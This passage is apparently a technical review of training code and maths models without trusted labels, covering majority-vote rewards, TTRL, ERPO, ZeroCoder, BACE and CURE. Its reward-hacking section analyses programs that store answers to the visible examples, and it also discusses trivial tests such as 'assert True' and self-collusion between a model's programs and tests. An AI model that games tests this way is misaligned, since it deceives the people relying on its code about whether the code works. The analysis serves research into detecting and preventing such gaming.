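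*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides more direct evidence on current models, although its models judged which of two responses was better and did not write programs. On one benchmark, RewardBench, the errors of strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a strong model and a small open-weight one. Adjusting for the difficulty of each item hardly changed the correlation among the strong models. Three of the strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

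Adding weaker models to a vote made the errors more independent but did not always make the vote more accurate. On RewardBench, those three models were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of six strong and five weak models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the strong models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three models.

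## Majority behaviour as a training reward

X-Coder's expected outputs come from a single vote before training, but voting can also be part of training. The model writes a group of programs that run on the same inputs, and training makes the programs whose outputs match the majority more likely. The updated model then writes another group, and the process repeats. If the first majority was wrong, more programs in the next group will probably contain the same mistake, so it can become more common with each round.

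### Test-time reinforcement learning

The idea comes from work on maths problems. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) called it test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on, without seeing their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model then trains on half of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for a final answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

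On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On the easier MATH-500, it worked almost as well as training on the true answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes nearly the same procedure, with the expectation that it will help as long as the majority answer is better than a single answer in every round.

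The gain on AIME is surprising, because the majority answer was at first right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right, an effect they call a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the right answer is 42. Of 16 solutions, two give 42, three give 7, and the other eleven each give a different wrong answer. The majority answer is then 7, so the three solutions that give 7 are wrongly rewarded and the two that give 42 wrongly get zero. The other eleven correctly get zero, so 11 of the 16 rewards are right.

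This argument explains less than it seems to. In the example, all three positive rewards go to wrong solutions, and both correct solutions get zero. Giving every solution zero would have been right for 14 of the 16 and taught the model nothing. The argument also depends on wrong answers being spread across many values. If nine solutions gave 7 and seven gave the correct answer, 42, all 16 rewards would be wrong.

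### A reward for programs

For programs, the vote is over their outputs. Xu and colleagues have the model write ten test inputs for each problem, one at a time, with instructions to make each different from the earlier ones. They add the example inputs from the problem description but ignore the expected outputs. The model then writes 16 programs, which all run on these inputs.

Let oᵢₖ be the output of program i on input k, K the number of inputs, and Mₖ the most common output on input k, or all of the most common outputs if several are tied. The Probe Consensus Reward of program i is

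sᵢ = (1/K) Σ_{k = 1…K} 1[oᵢₖ is in Mₖ]

A program's reward is the share of inputs on which it gives a majority output. If it crashes or runs out of time on an input, it gets no credit for that input and isn't counted when determining the majority.

Training uses each program's score relative to the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the 16 scores and σ their standard deviation. An update makes programs with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. This group-normalised update comes from a widely used training algorithm called GRPO. If all 16 programs get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

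Xu and colleagues give an example where the reward scores every correct program above every wrong one. The task was to count the lists of numbers that satisfy certain limits, and on one input the correct answer was 2. Of the 16 programs, seven returned 2, four returned 3, three returned 0 and two returned 1. The seven correct programs were a minority, but they formed the largest group with matching outputs. Over all ten generated inputs, each correct program scored 1 and the nine wrong programs scored less.

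In another example, the reward could not detect a mistake. The task was to add up 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the total exceeded a billion. All 16 programs agreed on every input tried, but two of them failed a hidden test with N = 2 and M = 29, where the total is 1,073,741,823. The generated inputs included M = 20 and M = 30 but none close enough to the limit to expose the mistake. Since all the scores were equal, training on these programs neither reinforced nor corrected the mistake.

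### Sixteen programs and some stored answers

A model can also learn to earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a problem description shows three examples. Some of the 16 programs store the answers to these examples and return 0 for any other input. The rest are correct, and the right answer is never 0. If the reward depended only on passing the three examples, all 16 programs would get full marks.

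The Probe Consensus Reward adds ten fresh inputs, for a total of 13 inputs. If three of the 16 programs use stored answers, the other 13 programs outvote them on every fresh input. If nine do, the majority output on every fresh input is 0.

| | Score | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 programs with stored answers | 3/13 = 0.23 | −2.08 |
| 13 correct programs | 1 | +0.48 |
| | | |
| 9 programs with stored answers | 1 | +0.88 |
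| 7 correct programs | 3/13 = 0.23 | −1.13 |

In the first group, the fresh inputs reveal which programs have stored answers, and training makes those programs less likely. In the second group, training makes the correct programs less likely. More fresh inputs would not prevent this, because the nine programs return 0 on those too.

Whether training encourages or discourages the trick therefore depends on how common it already is. If 40% of the model's programs use stored answers and the rest are correct, programs with stored answers form a majority (nine or more) in about 14% of groups of 16, so most updates discourage the trick. If 60% use stored answers, such programs form a majority in about 72% of groups, and most updates encourage it.

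### How often agreement was wrong

Xu and colleagues checked the reward against LiveCodeBench's hidden tests, using two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

| Score of the program | Wrong, Qwen3-4B | Wrong, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority output on every input) | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.25 or less | 91.1% | 91.0% |

Programs that fully agreed with the majority were wrong about half the time, while programs with low agreement scores were almost always wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement is good evidence that a program is wrong, but they consider high agreement poor evidence of correctness.

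Part of this difference exists because most of the programs were wrong. Qwen3-4B is right 26% of the time on this benchmark, so the odds that one of its programs is right are about 0.35 to 1. Among programs with a perfect score, the odds are about 1.26 to 1, or 3.6 times as high. Among those with a score of 0.5 or less, they are about a quarter as high. For this model, a perfect score is therefore about as strong as evidence that a program is right as a low score is that it is wrong. For training, however, it matters how often each update is right, and penalising a low score is right far more often than rewarding a perfect one.

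A perfect score also doesn't require a large majority. In the list-counting example, the seven correct programs got perfect scores with fewer than half of the 16 votes. Because the reward credits every tied output, 16 programs that all gave different outputs would each get full credit. Groups like this may account for some of the wrong programs with perfect scores.

More inputs made the reward slightly more accurate. With one generated input, a correct program scored higher than a wrong one in 70.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This rose to 79.0% with ten inputs but only to 79.9% with twenty. The gain may have slowed because the model's inputs kept missing the same special cases, or because the remaining wrong programs shared mistakes that no input can expose.

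### Why more samples do not correct a wrong majority

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, in which case the vote would still choose it even with unlimited samples. Or that answer may be right, but a small sample favours another one.

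They work this out for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most frequent answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote among m samples picks the less frequent answer. The chance that the vote is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the most frequent answer is right, U equals V, and sampling noise is the only source of error. If it is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and noise is the only thing that can save the vote. When a single sample is right with probability ρ, the noise is limited by

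V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Suppose 40% of samples are right, so that ρ − ½ is −0.1. A single sample is then wrong with probability 0.6. But with 64 samples, V is at most exp(−1.28), or 0.28, so the vote is wrong with probability at least 0.72. With 256 samples, V is at most exp(−5.12), or 0.006, and the vote is wrong with probability at least 0.99. The bound is conservative. With 64 samples, the vote is actually wrong with probability about 0.95 if a coin flip decides ties.

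The two-answer case most resembles a task that is easy to misread in one way, where nearly every program follows either the correct reading or that misreading.

Since the votes alone cannot reveal a wrong majority, Wang and colleagues only try to reduce the harm from sampling noise. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It still collapsed in two, both on AIME 2025 contest problems, where the models started with less than 1% accuracy.

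### How training collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically where repeated voting leads. Let p be the chance that the model gives the majority answer to a question. If training on one vote continued until it had its full effect, the new chance would be

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step covers only part of that distance, but it goes in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

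He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, using the majority vote as the reward worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent with each other while its accuracy on three benchmarks fell. They varied the batch size, the number of samples and other settings, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

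A tester who saw only the reward would think training was going well. Wang and colleagues show an extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that gave the majority answer rose towards 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with training sets of 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others. This would make the method safer for its original purpose, adapting a model to a small set of questions, than for general training.

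How long a model can train before it collapses also depends on what it already knows. He and colleagues measured the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were correct. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Qwen models improved at maths and science with rewards based on their own answers, but Llama models, which had less training in those subjects, did not.

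### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why the early gains are so large even if wrong votes strengthen wrong answers. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to the same parameters. In the paper's experiments, a problem's own contribution caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One step of training on the votes improved the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 maths problems with a wrong majority answer, because of the other problems' contributions.

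A wrong vote therefore does lasting harm only if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction. Suppose the vote is wrong on a share ε of the problems. In a large batch, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update from true answers, approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here s_e is the typical size of the misdirected part of a wrong vote's contribution, and s_g is the typical size of a true answer's contribution. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how consistently these contributions point in the same direction from one problem to the next. If the errors have nothing in common, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection vanishes, no matter how many votes are wrong.

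Wilson and colleagues tested how reward errors affect the training update by reversing some of the true rewards. The update kept its direction when they reversed 30% at random, but lost it when they reversed the same share by a common rule, which picked the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. In five models working on maths problems, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to each other as random rewards.

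This result concerns single updates, and small errors can still add up over a long run. Training on true answers also gave better final results. Conditions may be less favourable for programs, because the same fault can affect many problems. A model that often uses stored answers, or fails to handle an empty list, would make related errors across the whole batch.

### What direct training did to code models

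Xu and colleagues trained both Qwen3 models on LiveCodeBench problems with the Probe Consensus Reward and the ordinary update. After 150 steps, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 had risen from 26.0% to 27.8%, but its pass@16 had fallen from 34.4% to 30.9%. On three other benchmarks, its average pass@1 fell from 13.8% to 13.3%. In a separate test with 256 programs per problem, the trained model solved 31.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems at least once, down from 40.1% before training.

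Two invented problems show how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls. 60% of the model's programs are correct on the first problem. On the second, 10% are correct and most of the rest share a mistake. Rewarding programs that match the majority's behaviour might raise the share of correct programs to 100% on the first problem and lower it to 1% on the second. Average pass@1 then rises from 35% to about 50%. Pass@16 barely changes on the first problem, because 16 attempts almost always included a correct program before training. On the second problem it falls from 81% to 15%, which brings the average down from 91% to 57%.

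*Majority Voting for Code Generation* reports a larger gain with a related reward. It sets the target outputs with Functional Majority Voting, the program-selection method described earlier. A program gets a reward of 1 if it matches the target on every input and 0 otherwise. Training with 128 programs per problem raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 30.8% to 36.9%. The share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. That drop is within the margin of error, but the share also fell in all three other versions of the experiment.

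The larger gain may be due to better inputs, since this experiment used the benchmark's own test inputs instead of model-written ones. The two experiments also used different models and different numbers of programs.

Even so, the trained model's 36.9% was below the 41.2% that the original model achieved when Functional Majority Voting chose among its programs. Voting among the trained model's programs gave 40.5%. Training gave the model some of the benefit of voting with fewer samples, but did not improve on the accuracy that voting had already reached. In a separate run that trained on half of the problems, accuracy on the other half rose from 31.6% to at most 34.5%, with a standard error of about three points.

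In Zuo and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, the trained model's answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* attributes the difference to a breakdown of the "Lucky Hit" in code, where programs often agreed on wrong solutions and many wrong programs therefore received the reward.

### Penalising only low agreement

Low scores were more reliable than high ones, so Xu and colleagues tried training on the low scores alone. They rank the 16 programs in each group and set Aᵢ to zero for the top half. The bottom half keep their values, which are usually negative. The update therefore makes unpopular programs less likely without directly rewarding the most popular ones.

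Used alone, penalties can make a model's output more and more random. Xu and colleagues therefore track its entropy, H, which is low when the model strongly prefers one next token and high when it spreads its choice over many. They add a penalty of

0.5 × max(0, H − 0.5)²

which has no effect until the entropy exceeds 0.5. They call the whole method ERPO. The table compares it with three other ways of training on LiveCodeBench.

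| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary update on agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Reward for passing the visible tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| Penalty for scores below 0.5, no entropy limit | 25.7% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 50.9% |

ERPO did best on all four measures, and three repetitions with the 4B model gave similar results. ERPO even beat training on the visible tests, which have trusted expected outputs. The simpler penalty raised pass@16 but not pass@1, and with the 8B model its entropy grew uncontrollably after about 50 steps.

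With the 4B model, pass@1 stayed between 36.4% and 36.9% whether training ignored the top 25%, 50% or 75% of each group. Ignoring only the top 10% gave 29.8%, so most of the damage in ordinary training seems to come from rewarding the programs that agree most.

The penalties contain no new information about the right answers, so the size of the gain needs an explanation. After ERPO, the 4B model solved more problems with 16 attempts than it had with 256 before. Its average pass@1 on the three other benchmarks also rose, from 13.8% to 25.4%, although it had not trained on their problems. This suggests that the model changed how it writes programs in general. Since the models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, the penalties may have restored some of the careful work that this mode normally produces. Gains were smaller on two collections of more practical tasks, with pass@1 rising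 from 35.5% to 39.2% on BigCodeBench and from 22.7% to 27.4% on the data-science problems in DS-1000.

Researchers working on maths problems have tried related remedies. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement on it meets a strict standard, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

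ERPO has no such evidence, so it cannot protect the correct programs when nine of the 16 use stored answers. It ignores eight of those nine, and the ninth keeps its positive value of 0.88. The seven correct programs are all in the bottom half and keep their penalty of −1.13. The update encourages the use of stored answers less than before, but it still makes correct programs less likely.

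## ZeroCoder: training a program writer and a test writer on each other

A majority reward compares programs only with each other, so it cannot expose a mistake that most of them share. Fan and colleagues built ZeroCoder to train a model to write both programs and tests. Better tests should make the reward for programs more accurate, and better programs should make it easier to recognise good tests. In its basic form, ZeroCoder uses no trusted tests or solutions. It raised the average program score for all three models tried, whereas rewarding only agreement between programs had given mixed results.

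### One model in two roles

The same model writes the programs and the tests, and the prompt determines which. It writes the tests as Python assertions, from the problem description alone. For each problem in a training step, ZeroCoder does the following:

1. Sample eight answers from the model in each role.
2. Run every program on every test and record the results in a passing matrix.
3. Apply a selector, which picks a set of trusted programs from the matrix.
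4. Give each selected program a reward of 1 and every other program 0.
5. Pick one selected program at random and use it to score the tests.

Training steps alternate between updating the model as a program writer and updating it as a test writer. Fan and colleagues tried four selectors: choosing the programs that pass the most tests, CodeT's rule, and B4 with two settings. Each run used the same selector throughout.

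The reward for a test has three parts:

reward = a + λm + f

Here a is 1 if the chosen program passes the test and 0 if it fails. A tool makes small changes to the chosen program, such as replacing < with ≤, and m is the share of these altered programs that fail the test. The last part, f, is 0 if the test can run and −1 if it can't. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model first learns to write correct tests and then more demanding ones.

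### Why a test must also catch altered programs

Without the second part, the model could get full agreement by writing "assert True", which every program passes. Writing a difficult test would be riskier, because the model would lose the reward if it got the expected output wrong.

Suppose a ticket costs $5 for children under 12 and $10 for everyone else, and the chosen program is correct. The tool makes four altered programs. Two also charge 12-year-olds $5, one charges children $6, and one charges everyone else $11.

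| Test | Chosen program passes | Altered programs that fail | Reward at the start | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assert True | yes | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age 5 costs $5 | yes | 1 of 4 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Age 12 costs $10 | yes | 3 of 4 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| assert False | no | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The test at the age limit earns the most, as it should. But under the published formula, "assert False" in the last row earns more than a correct but easy test, because it fails every program and so catches all the altered ones. The actual code probably avoids this by counting only tests that the original program passes. Before training, 82.5% of the smallest model's tests on LiveCodeBench were wrong, yet its tests caught only 3.0% of altered programs. That figure would have been far higher if wrong tests had counted.

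*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called self-collusion, in which a model that can see its own program writes easy tests for it. ZeroCoder avoids this by hiding the programs from the test writer. Code-A1 shows the programs to the test writer but trains it as a separate model, with a higher reward when programs fail. Code-A1 also needs a trusted solution for every problem to check the tests.

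### Dropping problems with too little variety

If all eight programs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. So before training, Fan and colleagues had the model write programs and tests for each of 5,000 problems from APPS, and kept only the problems whose passing matrix had a rank of at least 2. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the remaining rows. The table shows four small matrices, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail on each of three tests.

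| Case | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Rank | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | drop |
| Everything passes | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | drop |
| One program crashes | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 | 1 | drop |
| Two kinds of behaviour | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 | 2 | keep |

The rank of a matrix of ones and zeros is at least 2 exactly when two programs pass different, non-empty sets of tests. The filter kept between 990 and 1,396 problems, depending on the model. About half of the 5,000 had rank 0, meaning that no program passed any test. *CoSPlay* (2026) points out that a test no program passes may still be valid and expose a mistake that all of them share, but the matrix alone cannot show this.

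The filter also keeps problems on which the majority is wrong. Suppose five programs and five tests follow a misreading, three of each are correct, and every test distinguishes the two readings. The rank is 2, so the problem stays. CodeT's rule then gives the misreading a score of 25 and the correct reading a score of 9, so the five wrong programs get the reward. The five wrong tests also score well, because the chosen program passes them and they can detect altered versions of it. The altered programs keep trivial tests from scoring well, but they don't protect against a shared misreading.

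### How a fixed selector can go wrong during training

A selector that works at the start of training may work less well later, because the programs and tests it judges keep changing. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift.

The simplest selector, which counts passed tests, shows how this can happen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derived a condition for when it works. As in B4's model, let θᵧ be the chance that a test is correct, and let θ₁ and θ₀ be the chances that a wrong program passes a correct test and a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and no wrong ones, so its average lead per test is

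μ = θᵧ(1 − θ₁) − (1 − θᵧ)θ₀

With enough independent tests, the correct program almost certainly wins if μ is positive and loses if it is negative.

Suppose 60% of tests are correct. At first, wrong programs pass half of the correct tests and 20% of the wrong ones, so μ is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, and counting works. Later, the remaining wrong programs are nearly right and pass 90% of the correct tests and 30% of the wrong ones. Now μ is 0.06 − 0.12 = −0.06, and the same rule favours wrong programs. 60% of the tests are still correct, but they no longer expose enough of the remaining mistakes.

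Fan and colleagues measured the drift by checking the programs selected for 300 training problems against the official tests at several points during training. The noise rate is the share of selected programs that fail these tests. With fixed selectors, it fluctuated and sometimes rose, even though the models were getting better at programming.

Poor calibration may not be the only cause, because training also makes the selected mistakes more common.

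### Resetting the selector with ten labelled problems

The proposed remedy, Dynamic B4, uses ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. Before every training step, the current model writes new programs and tests for these problems. B4 then selects programs using each of 80 combinations of its two settings, and the training step uses the combination that most often picked a correct program.

This measurement is coarse because ten problems allow only eleven possible scores, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. Even so, using 50 or 100 labelled problems gave similar results. Recalibration took about 2% of each step's time, while running the programs and their altered versions took 83%.

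Dynamic B4's noise rate stayed below that of the fixed selectors. But under all 80 combinations, B4 still assumes that matching mistakes are coincidences, so recalibration changes how much weight it gives the evidence but doesn't allow it to detect a shared mistake.

### Results by model and benchmark

Each model trained for 150 steps on the filtered APPS problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with one program, written by always choosing the most likely next token. "Fixed B4" is the version with α at 1,000 and β₀ at 10,000, trained without labels. The APPS column combines 300 test problems of three difficulty levels.

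| Model and training | LiveCodeBench | MBPP | APPS | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 4.8 | 60.3 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Fixed B4 | 4.2 | 64.3 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Recalibrated B4 | 5.4 | 65.6 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.7 | 79.9 | 23.0 | 8.3 |
| Fixed B4 | 24.1 | 79.9 | 30.0 | 14.7 |
| Recalibrated B4 | 25.3 | 79.9 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 15.1 | 83.6 | 29.7 | 8.0 |
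| Fixed B4 | 20.5 | 84.9 | 36.3 | 13.7 |
| Recalibrated B4 | 23.5 | 84.9 | 39.3 | 13.7 |

The 4B and 7B models gained most on APPS, the source of the training problems, and little or nothing on MBPP, while the 1.5B model gained most on MBPP. Fan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved by 14.5% without labels and 21.6% with recalibration. These are relative increases in an average that counts each difficulty level of APPS as a separate benchmark, and they amount to about 5 and 7.5 percentage points. If APPS is counted only once, the relative gains are 14% and 18%.

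The next table gives the paper's average for every kind of training.

| Training | 1.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Programs only, tests written before training | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Programs only, tests written during training | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, most tests passed | 18.8 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder, CodeT | 20.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, B4 with β₀ at 10,000 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
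| ZeroCoder, B4 with β₀ at 100,000 | 19.0 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder, recalibrated B4 | 21.1 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Recalibrated B4, no reward for catching altered programs | 19.2 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Trusted solutions and tests | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The 14.5% comes from the best of the four fixed selectors. The other three raised the 7B model's average by only 1% to 5%, and someone without labels would not have known which of the four to use.

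The ten labelled problems also supplied true rewards in the recalibrated runs. To separate the effect of these rewards from that of recalibration, Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same true rewards. With the 7B model, the best fixed selector then reached 37.4, compared with 42.2 for recalibrated B4, which also came first with the other two models. The fixed selector that had scored best without true rewards fell from 39.8 to 37.1 with them. Correct information on ten problems is unlikely to have done that much harm, so results may vary by two or three points between runs. The paper reports only one run for each combination.

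### Tests, ablations and the comparison with true answers

Training also made the 7B model's tests stronger. With recalibrated B4, the average test went from catching 6.2% of altered programs to 18.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.6% to 38.6% on MBPP, and the tests became slightly more accurate. With fixed B4, the tests also became stronger, but the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4% to 75.2%.

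Removing the reward for catching altered programs eliminated almost all of the 7B model's gain in programming, but only about half to two thirds of the smaller models' gains. Qwen3-4B's tests barely improved, catching 9.3% of altered programs on LiveCodeBench before training and 9.6% after, yet its programming average rose by 5.4 points. Better tests are unlikely to explain most of that gain.

Changing the filter had a smaller effect. Performance improved as the required rank rose, then fell at a threshold of 4, which left only 217 to 428 problems.

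Training on trusted solutions and tests gave nearly the same averages as recalibrated B4, and a slightly lower one for the 4B model. This is an impressive result for ten labelled problems, but 150 steps is a short run. In the maths experiments by He and colleagues, training on majority rewards also worked about as well as training on true answers at first, and the model got worse only later.

### Does this contradict the failures of majority rewards?

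The closest comparison is with Xu and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps without its step-by-step reasoning mode. Rewarding agreement between programs raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by 1.8 percentage points. ZeroCoder without labels raised the score by 1.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the selector, although its training included no LiveCodeBench problems.

The results differ more on Codeforces problems, which neither experiment used for training. The agreement reward lowered the score from 9.8% to 8.5%, while ZeroCoder raised it from 8.3% to between 12.3% and 14.7%. But Qwen3-4B also reached 12.3% with training only in program writing, which means much of this gain didn't depend on training the test writer.

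ZeroCoder may also lower the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts, as the majority rewards of Xu and colleagues and of *Majority Voting for Code Generation* did. Fan and colleagues measured only how often a single program was correct, so ZeroCoder could have made the model more consistent without enabling it to solve more problems.

Training only the program writer on generated tests lowered the average score for all three models, so generated tests alone cannot explain ZeroCoder's better results. Fan and colleagues conclude that the test writer has to improve too. However, those runs also had no selector, and a program got the reward only if it passed every test. If 69% of tests are correct, as on MBPP before the 7B model's training, eight tests are all correct only 5% of the time, so correct programs would usually have received no reward. A run with a selector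 and an untrained test writer would have separated the effect of the selector from the effect of training the test writer.

Filtering is a more plausible explanation for part of the difference. It removes the problems on which no program passes any test. Many of these are probably too hard for the model, and a majority is most likely to be wrong on such problems. Fan and colleagues got better results with the filter than without it.

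The few labels can explain the extra gain from recalibration, but not the gains from the fixed selectors. The fixed selectors also relied on some outside information, because B4's settings came from earlier experiments that used trusted tests to compare settings.

The selector's errors may also partly cancel out. Wilson and colleagues proved that if each reward is independently reversed with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 20% of rewards were reversed, the update would keep 60% of its size. Errors from a programming mistake that recurs across problems would not cancel out.

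### BACE: tying agreement to the public examples

Ten labelled problems can improve a selector's settings, but they give no direct evidence about which programs are correct on any other problem. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) gets such evidence from the one to three worked examples in each problem's description. It keeps a collection of programs and a collection of tests for each problem, and has the model revise both over ten rounds without training the model.

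BACE assigns every program and generated test a probability of being correct, called its belief, which starts at 0.2. It assumes that a correct program passes a wrong test 10% of the time, while a wrong program passes a correct test 20% of the time and a wrong test 25% of the time. If a program passes a test with belief b, the odds that the program is correct are multiplied by

(b + 0.1(1 − b)) / (0.2b + 0.25(1 − b))

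At the starting belief of 0.2, this factor is only 1.17. Once the test's belief reaches 0.9, it is 4.4. (BACE can also scale these updates down to avoid settling on an answer too early.)

The public examples are the anchors, and their belief is always 1. Passing one multiplies a program's odds by 5, and failing one reduces them to zero. In each round, BACE first updates the programs using the anchors, then the tests using the programs, and finally the programs using the generated tests. A test's belief falls if a program with a belief below about 5% passes it. Programs and tests that agree with each other therefore cannot raise each other's beliefs if the programs fail a public example.

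If two programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, the model writes code to search for an input on which their outputs differ. Each output then becomes the expected output in a new test, although at least one must be wrong when the task has a single correct answer.

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems. With gpt-oss-120b, it solved 72.5%, compared with 57.5% for a single program and 67.5% for CodeSIM, the best competing method. They also added the method's parts one at a time on the 37 hardest problems.

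| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program | 26.1% |
| Several programs, filtered with the public examples | 29.7% |
| The same, ranked with generated tests | 33.3% |
| Revising programs using only the public examples | 41.4% |
| Revising programs with generated tests that stay fixed | 44.1% |
| Revising programs and tests | 49.6% |

Most of the improvement came without any generated tests. Adding and revising them solved about three more problems out of 37, with a standard deviation of about two problems between runs. Every version used the public examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they keep programs and tests from converging on the same mistake. The examples cannot catch a mistake that doesn't affect any of them, or a program that simply stores their answers.

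### CURE: trusted tests for every training problem

CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, also trains one model to write both programs and tests. It needs no ground-truth code (trusted solutions), but it still uses ground truth in the form of trusted tests, which are available for all of its roughly 4,500 training problems from CodeContests.

These tests determine both rewards. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct only if it passes them all. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

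Suppose six of 16 programs are correct. A test earns 8 if all six correct programs pass it and eight of the ten wrong ones fail it. It earns −3 if it rejects a correct program and accepts three wrong ones. "Assert True" earns 0, so CURE discourages trivial tests, using the model's own failed attempts instead of altered programs.

Wang and colleagues compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. Across two Qwen2.5 models and five benchmarks, CURE raised test accuracy by an average of 37.8 percentage points and program accuracy by an average of 5.3 points.

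In another experiment, a 4B model already trained with CURE wrote the tests for training a separate 14B model. After 150 steps, the 14B model had improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The 14B model's own training used no labels, but the 4B model had learned from trusted tests.
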